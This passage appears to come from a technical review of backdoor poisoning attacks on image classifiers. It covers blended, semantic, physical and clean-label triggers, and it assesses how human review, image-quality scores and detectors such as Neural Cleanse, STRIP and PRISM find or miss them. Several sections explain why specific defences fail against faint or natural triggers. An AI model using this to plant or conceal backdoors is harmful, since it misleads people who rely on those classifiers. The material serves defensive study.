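| Rare features supply few examples | Counted: CIFAR-10 has 30 green cars in 50,000 training pictures |
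| Common features cost more accuracy through label conflict | Follows from the labels, but not measured at different frequencies |
| Common features cause more accidental activations | Argued, with accidental activation itself measured |

Clean accuracy can rise with the poisoning rate, as Wenger and colleagues found with the jeans trigger. Attack success rose too. They don't explain why accuracy rose. One possibility is that a few pictures of jeans act as label noise, while a larger number lets the network learn to tell the jeans from the guitars and motorcycles.

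An attacker can also avoid the trade-off by making examples instead of finding them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added the director's name to ordinary film reviews during training, so the network could learn the name even if it was rare in real reviews. Similarly, they used a toy Android figure as a trigger on ImageNet and drew green and yellow rectangles on the training pictures to represent it. The backdoor worked 99% of the time, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Few ordinary photographs are likely to contain that toy, so the small loss probably comes from interference, perhaps in pictures that already contain green and yellow shapes.

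## What human reviewers and automatic detectors can find

A backdoor that doesn't reduce a model's accuracy can still leave evidence in the training images, their labels or the finished model. Blended and semantic triggers leave different kinds of evidence, and human reviewers and automatic detectors find different kinds.

### Pictures and labels

A reviewer may miss a faint blended pattern, and has no reason to suspect a plainly visible pair of sunglasses. An investigator who finds a cartoon mixed into 500 photographs has proof that someone edited them. An unedited photograph of a purple car contains no sign of tampering, although its label is wrong.

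A reviewer can detect either trigger from a false label, but has to find the picture first. The smallest blended attack in the main 2017 face experiment used 115 poisoned pictures among about 600,000. A reviewer who checked 300 at random would have about a 6% chance of seeing any of them.

Poisoned pictures are easier to notice when reviewers check one class at a time. If the target person has 400 real pictures and 115 poisoned ones are added, 22% of the pictures under that name show somebody else, so a sample of 20 would contain four or five of them on average. Checking 20 pictures for each of the 1,283 people would mean looking at about 25,700 pictures. A random sample of that size from the whole collection would also contain about five poisoned pictures, but they would be scattered among honest labelling mistakes and would look much more like accidents than four or five wrong pictures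 in a sample of 20 under one name.

The mislabelled pictures should also have something in common, and a reviewer who views them side by side may notice it, for example that they all show purple cars. A faint pattern won't show up this way, but averaging the pictures can reveal it, because the pattern stays the same while everything else varies. Suppose pixel values vary by about 60 levels from picture to picture, and the pattern's values vary by about 75 levels across the image. In the average of 100 pictures blended at a ratio of 0.2, the pattern contributes a variation of 15 levels and the photographs about 5. At a blend ratio of 0.02, it would take about 15,000 pictures to make the pattern equally clear.

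Clean-label poisoning leaves no false label for a reviewer to find, which is why Abbasi and colleagues consider it much stealthier. The reviewer has to notice the trigger itself or the changes that make the picture harder to recognise.

### Image-quality scores

Researchers often use image-quality scores in place of human viewers. Liu and colleagues use three scores that compare a poisoned picture with its original. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change in pixel value:

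$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is measured in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change to the image. If a pattern typically differs from the picture by 100 intensity levels, blending it at a ratio of 0.2 changes pixels by about 20 levels and gives a PSNR of 22 decibels. At 0.02, the change is 2 levels and the PSNR is 42 decibels. PSNR doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged, so it can't explain why Chen and colleagues found noise harder to see than a cartoon.

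The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and structure of matching small areas. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\mu'}{\mu^2+\mu'^2}\cdot\frac{2\sigma\sigma'}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2}\cdot\frac{c}{\sigma\sigma'}$$

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the original area, μ′ and σ′ are those of the poisoned one, and $c$ is the covariance between them. Identical pictures score 1. Suppose a white part of a cartoon (value 250) covers skin with an average value of 100. Blending at 0.2 raises the average to 130 and reduces the contrast by a fifth, which gives 0.967 × 0.976 × 1 = 0.94. At 0.02, the result is 0.999. The first score looks good too, although Hello Kitty is visible as a watermark at that ratio.

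The third score, learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), measures how differently a pretrained network represents the two pictures, so a lower score means a better-hidden trigger. Liu and colleagues found the *BadNets* patch easy to see on all three scores. FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in the picture's frequency components, had a PSNR above 40 and an SSIM of 1.00. The blended trigger scored between the two.

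Wu and colleagues combined SSIM with several other measures. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the poisoned pictures as a group with clean pictures of the target class, while BRISQUE rates the quality of a single picture without a reference picture. They also used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to rate quality and naturalness. For most attacks, poisoned and clean pictures differed little. The two exceptions they discuss generate their triggers without limiting how visible the result is.

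Image-quality scores are of little use for measuring how visible a semantic trigger is in an unedited photograph. PSNR and SSIM compare an image with its original, but an unedited photograph is its own original, so it gets a perfect score even if the trigger is a bright yellow hat. BRISQUE would mostly measure the photograph's focus and noise. FID would give purple cars labelled "bird" a bad score, but only because cars don't look like birds, so it would measure the false label and not the trigger's visibility.

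### What automatic detectors assume

Many detectors rely on one of three assumptions about how a backdoored network behaves. (Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on another, that the network fits poisoned pictures unusually early.)

Neural Cleanse, a detection program, assumes that the defender can reconstruct the trigger because it is small. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign any picture to that class. Making a network classify dogs and ships as birds normally requires a large change, but a small trigger is enough if the network has a backdoor targeting that class. If most classes need changes to about 100 pixels and "bird" needs only 20, "bird" is probably the target class. The program converts this difference into an anomaly score and reports a backdoor if the score is above 2. A pattern blended across the whole picture fits the assumption poorly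 because it changes every pixel slightly rather than a few pixels a lot.

Other detectors assume that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's neuron activations. Among the training pictures labelled "bird", the network recognises the real birds by their features and the poisoned dogs by the trigger, so the two groups should activate different neurons. Activation Clustering groups the pictures of each class by their activations, while Spectral Signatures looks for pictures whose activations are statistical outliers. Pictures with blended triggers often form a compact cluster of their own, as these detectors assume.

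A detector called STRIP assumes that the backdoor still works when the defender mixes the suspect picture with others. It blends each incoming picture with several random clean ones and records the network's predictions. A dog mixed with a ship, a horse and a truck should produce varied answers, but a dog with a strong trigger should produce "bird" every time. STRIP measures this variation by the entropy of the predicted probabilities $p_i$:

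$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

STRIP mixes an input with several clean images and averages the entropy of the network's predictions. With ten classes, entropy ranges from zero, when the network is certain, to 3.3 bits, when all classes are equally likely. A low average is suspicious because it suggests that a trigger is keeping the prediction the same across the mixtures. But mixing also weakens the trigger. In an equal mixture, a pattern blended at 0.2 has a weight of 0.1, and a network that learned it at 0.2 may no longer respond. STRIP should therefore work better on solid patches than on faint blends.

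### Four defences tested on real objects

Wenger and colleagues tested all four programs on the physical triggers from their 2020 study, except the earrings. They used ten backdoored models per object, one for each target person, with a poisoning rate of 25%. The Neural Cleanse column shows the share of these models it flagged. The other columns show the share of poisoned pictures each program caught.

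| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 models. Sunglasses and bandanas are large, so the smallest change that imitates them may not be unusually small. But Neural Cleanse also missed the tattoos every time, and they were small, so size can't explain all the misses.

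STRIP missed most triggered pictures when set to wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. Wenger and colleagues explain that a real object becomes hard to see when STRIP mixes the photograph with another, so the network gives varied answers, as it would for a clean picture. A high-contrast digital pattern stays visible after mixing.

Spectral Signatures caught more than 40% of the poisoned pictures, but removing them and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. This may be because too many poisoned pictures remained. The training set contained about 143 of them, so removing 44% would leave about 80. That is still about 16% of the data if all the clean pictures remain, and Wenger and colleagues had found that 15% could be enough for these attacks.

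Activation Clustering caught about half of the poisoned pictures but also flagged 58% to 74% of the clean ones, so it was no better than guessing. Wenger and colleagues blame the assumption that poisoned and clean pictures form separate clusters, because pictures with and without the object activated many of the same neurons. That explanation is plausible for real objects in general, but it doesn't explain the differences between them. Sunglasses had by far the least overlap, yet neither clustering method caught many more of the pictures poisoned with sunglasses than of those poisoned with other objects.

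The high poisoning rate may also have contributed. The target class contained about 43 clean pictures and 143 poisoned ones, and clustering methods usually treat the smaller or less typical group as suspicious, which in this case would be the clean pictures. Wenger and colleagues didn't run the defences on a digital trigger in the same networks, so the test can't separate the effect of using real objects from the effect of the high poisoning rate. The four defences also date from 2018 and 2019, and later ones use different approaches.

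### Conspicuous to people, inconspicuous in the network

A trigger that people don't notice may still be detectable inside the network. Liu and colleagues measured this with a stealth score based on their mutual-information estimates for the last hidden layer. At several points in training, they compared the target class with the average of the other classes on how much information the layer carried about the input picture and about the network's prediction. The score is the average size of these differences, so a lower score means a better-hidden backdoor.

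| Trigger | CIFAR-10, 10% poisoned | CIFAR-10, 1% poisoned | House numbers, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* patch | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Blended | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Slight warping | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Clean-label patch | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

The clean-label attack used different poisoning rates of 25%, 10% and 25% of the target class. In all three settings, the visible patch scored lower than the blended trigger, but it had the lowest score overall only in the first. FTrojan, which had nearly perfect image-quality scores, had the highest stealth score (0.55) of the six attacks tested on CIFAR-10 at the 10% rate.

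The gap between patch and blend has no consistent cause. At 10% on CIFAR-10, the two triggers differed almost entirely in the information about predictions, where the patch scored 0.17 and the blend 0.50. At 1%, the patch stood out less than the blend in the information about the input (0.47 against 0.71) but more in the information about predictions (0.49 against 0.37). Small differences in the overall score therefore may not mean much, especially since Liu and colleagues give no margin of error.

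A low stealth score also doesn't make a backdoor hard to remove. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and scored each pair by how far the defence lowered attack success without harming clean accuracy. Most defences did well against the *BadNets* patch, but the blended trigger resisted most of them on every dataset. Calculating the stealth score requires knowing which pictures are poisoned, so the score describes how a network processes a trigger rather than how easily a defender would find it.

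Neither comparison included semantic triggers. An unedited photograph leaves the original object at least as intact as a patch does, so a semantic trigger might behave more like the patch than the blend. Nobody has measured this with their score.

### Recovering a blended pattern from the training data

The variance-based defence by Aseervatham and colleagues searches the training set for a fixed pattern and needs no trusted clean pictures. It trains a very small network, which can learn a simple trigger but not what birds look like. For each class, it takes the 20 pictures that this network classifies most confidently, because these are the most likely to be poisoned. It then finds the pixels that most affect the network's output and keeps those that vary little across the 20 pictures.

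The program averages the 20 pictures at those pixels to get a candidate trigger. It pastes the candidate onto pictures from other classes and discards it if the small network doesn't assign those pictures to the suspect class. If the candidate passes, the program trains a detector to find the pattern in the rest of the data. An investigator can also see from the candidate roughly what the trigger looks like.

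Aseervatham and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged pictures that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned pictures that the program flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a program flags 100 pictures and 90 of them are among the 120 poisoned ones, its precision is 90%, its recall is 75% and its F1 score is 82%. The table gives the average scores for blended triggers with 10% of the training set poisoned. The attack had two versions, one in which all the poisoned pictures had the same target class and another in which every class was a target for pictures from a different class.

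| Blend ratio | CIFAR-10, one target | CIFAR-10, every class | Tiny ImageNet, one target | Tiny ImageNet, every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 56% | 83% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 72% | 94% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 92% | 98% | 43% |

Blending a trigger at a ratio of 0.1 leaves 81% of a pixel's variance, so low variance alone would be weak evidence of a trigger. The good results at that ratio are probably due largely to the small network, which identifies the pixels that matter.

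The results for one target class come from an unusually easy case. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 pictures each. Relabelling 10% of the whole dataset as one class gives that class more than 20 times as many pictures as any other, which a developer could notice by counting labels. When every class is a target, the counts stay equal and only a tenth of each class is poisoned. Other methods also struggled in this setting. SCAn, a clustering method that matched the variance-based defence on CIFAR-10 with one target, scored zero at ratios of 0.1 and 0.2. AGPD scored 71% at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, better than the variance-based defence, but it uses ten trusted clean pictures per class.

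Four of the six patterns also covered only 3 × 3 pixels, and only one covered the whole picture. The method is designed for triggers that stay the same from picture to picture, so it should fail on a varied feature such as racing stripes.

### Searching a catalogue of accessories

*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) combines trigger reconstruction with a list of likely objects. The program first searches for a change that makes the network return the target person for any face. The search favours compact changes with few edges, but it usually produces a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. The program then pastes pictures of real accessories onto clean faces, each at the position and size that best match the smudge, and ranks the accessories by how often they make the network return the target person.

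Raj and colleagues tested the program on 50 backdoored networks, each triggered by a different accessory (sunglasses, a bow tie, a fake moustache, a hat or a mask, in various colours). The catalogue contained 50 similar accessories but not the exact ones the attackers had used. In 74% of cases, the program's five highest-ranked accessories included one of the right type and colour. A brute-force search, which pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes, succeeded in 56% of cases. When they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the program's success rate fell to 68% and the brute-force search's to 38%, so the reconstructed smudge helps more when there are more objects to try.

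In 92% of the networks, the accessory the program found activated the backdoor on more than 80% of faces. The program can therefore find an accessory that works even when it isn't the one the attacker used. For ten backdoors that required two accessories together, the program identified the right type and colour only 20% of the time, and brute force never did.

In these tests, the program was given the target person's identity. Deciding whether a network has a backdoor is harder, because the program has to search every class and an accessory may fool a clean network too. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues report that it caught 94% of the backdoored ones but also flagged half of the clean ones. If one network in 100 had a backdoor, only about 2% of the flagged networks would be backdoored. Raj and colleagues suggest that some false alarms are real weaknesses that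 arose by accident, which fits the natural backdoors that Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models. Both the attackers and the program added accessories digitally, so the results don't show how well the method would find an object that was really in the photographs.

### Comparing a purchased model with reference models

Berta and colleagues designed their method for a consumer-protection authority that secretly tests a company selling model training. The authority sends the company a dataset and exact training instructions, then checks whether the model it gets back contains a backdoor. The backdoors in this study are whole out-of-distribution groups, such as a category of fruit and vegetables that the company adds to the class "horse".

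The authority first trains 14 clean models and 14 poisoned ones from the same dataset and instructions. It then gives the purchased model and each clean reference model the same pictures, and compares their raw class scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$, using the cosine distance:

$$d=1-\frac{z_1\cdot z_2}{\lVert z_1\rVert\,\lVert z_2\rVert}$$

Scores of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 2, 0) have a distance of zero because their proportions are the same, while (5, 1, 0) and (1, 5, 0) have a distance of 0.62. The most reliable summary was the standard deviation of these distances across the pictures, probably because a backdoor changes the response to some pictures much more than to others. The authority takes the median result over the clean reference models and calls the purchased model poisoned if that median exceeds a threshold. It chooses the threshold that best separates the clean and poisoned models in its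 own pool.

To test the method, Berta and colleagues judged each of the 28 models using the other 27. Every poisoned model had a randomly chosen group and target class, so the method didn't depend on knowing the company's choice. The table shows their results as the number of models each method classified correctly. Guessing would get 14 right on average.

| Method | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | Imagenette, normal training | Imagenette, adversarial training |
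|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference models, ordinary test pictures | 26 | 28 | 26 | 28 |
| ModelDiff | 25 | 26 | 18 | 25 |
| SCALE-UP, best version | 20 | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| K-Arm | 19 | 13 | 14 | 14 |

Adversarial training trains a model on pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. It made clean and poisoned models easier to tell apart, so Berta and colleagues advise the authority to request it. They also measured distance with ModelDiff, a method for detecting copied models. SCALE-UP checks whether a prediction stays the same when the pixel values are multiplied. K-Arm searches for small triggers, as Neural Cleanse does, and probably fails because these backdoors have none.

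A company that knows about the test might try to keep its model close to a clean one. In a harder trial of 50 models that included such attempts, the method classified 37 correctly with ordinary test pictures. It classified 43 correctly with pictures generated from the purchased model to strongly activate a class without resembling its real members. When the backdoor had added fruit and vegetables to "horse", some of the generated "horses" looked like fruit, which also gives the authority a clue to what the company added.

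Generated pictures sometimes work less well than ordinary training pictures. On a face dataset where the backdoor was an extra person, generated pictures led to 15 correct answers out of 28, compared with 24 for training pictures. The method takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model, although the authority can reuse the reference models as long as the task stays secret. It may also flag a company that only trained for less time than agreed to save money.

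The method compares models trained on data that the authority trusts. If an outsider had already poisoned the dataset, the reference models would learn the same backdoor and the comparison wouldn't reveal it. If the pictures used for the comparison contained few purple cars, a backdoor triggered by purple cars would also be harder to find than one triggered by an added group of fruit.

### A second model as an outside check

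A defender can also use a different model to check whether each of the classifier's answers is plausible. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language model, which learns from pictures paired with text and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. The paper's system, PRISM, normally uses CLIP and needs neither the training data nor the suspect classifier's parameters.

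For every picture, PRISM compares CLIP's score for the class that the classifier returned, $S_{\text{returned}}$, with CLIP's highest score for any other class, $S_{\text{other}}$:

$$\Delta=\exp(S_{\text{returned}}-S_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the classifier labels a picture of a dog as a bird. If CLIP gives "bird" a score of 1 and "dog" a score of 4, Δ is about 0.05. If the picture showed a bird and the scores were reversed, Δ would be about 20. When Δ is unusually low for the returned class, PRISM uses CLIP's answer instead. PRISM then uses the test pictures it accepts to keep updating its cutoff for "unusually low" and its representation of each class.

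Xu and colleagues compared PRISM with eight existing defences against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the attack success rates that remained after several of these defences were applied. FLIP and GCB are "clean-image" attacks, which poison the data with ordinary pictures, and are the closest to semantic triggers of the attacks compared. The last column shows the average over all 11 attacks.

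| Defence | Patch | Blended | FLIP | GCB | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 100% | 92.0% |
| SCALE-UP | 0.2% | 97.5% | 0.1% | 100% | 83.7% |
| TeCo | 26.4% | 0.8% | 50.0% | 100% | 86.3% |
| Refine | 1.7% | 2.9% | 30.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| CLIP alone | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 86.7% |
| PRISM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 4.4% | 93.2% |

TeCo checks whether predictions stay consistent when the image is corrupted, and Refine transforms the image to neutralise a trigger. Both worked well against the blended trigger, but neither affected GCB, which still succeeded every time under seven of the eight existing defences. Used on its own, CLIP resisted every attack because it was not trained on the poisoned data, but it was less accurate than the attacked classifier. PRISM combined CLIP with that classifier and was slightly more accurate than the classifier without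 a defence, presumably because CLIP also corrected some errors that the attack had not caused.

CLIP can help even when its own accuracy on the task is low. On its own, it correctly classified only 25% of traffic signs, compared with 98% for the specialised classifier. PRISM still cut the success rate of a blended trigger on that dataset to 2.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

The method should suit many semantic triggers, because a model that wasn't trained on purple cars labelled "bird" would still classify a purple car as a car. Face recognition is harder because CLIP can't match a photo of a company's employee to the right name on a list, so a defender would probably need a second face-recognition network trained on separate data. Xu and colleagues also warn that public vision-language models may not cover some specialised fields well enough. The check fails if the second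 model has a backdoor with the same trigger and target class. In a test of this case, the attack succeeded 100% of the time.

### What to check for each kind of trigger

If the trigger may be a blended pattern, the training data is the best place to start. A defender can count the labels, review a sample from every class and average any mislabelled pictures. Clustering and variance-based programs are also worth running, but a clean result means little if the pattern may be very faint or the attacker may have targeted many classes. A defender who has only the finished model shouldn't rely on a search for small triggers, but can compare the model's answers with those of an independent model.

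When the trigger is a natural feature such as a car's colour, the pixels contain no evidence of tampering, so the defender should look for mislabelled pictures that share both a feature and a wrong class. In the finished model, the equivalent sign is a group of pictures that it often misclassifies, with nearly all the errors going to one class. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a trigger can look just like any other feature, so a program can detect that the model treats purple cars differently, but a person has to decide whether it should.

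To check for a physical trigger, reviewers need new photographs of several people wearing a range of accessories, and they need to run the same test on an unpoisoned model for comparison. Accessories other than the trigger can also activate the backdoor, which can help the defender find it. When Wenger and colleagues tried 26 other accessories on models with a bandana backdoor, more than half of the accessories activated it over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was harder to find by chance, since only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated it. A catalogue search like the one by Raj and colleagues can help reviewers choose which objects to photograph first.

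A defender who suspects that a supplier has added a whole out-of-distribution group can compare the model with reference models if the training data and instructions are known. A first test that takes less work is to give the model many pictures that belong to none of its classes. Berta and colleagues found that a poisoned class often attracted such pictures even when they came from outside the added group. Some classes in clean models also attracted them, so this test can only show which classes deserve a closer look.
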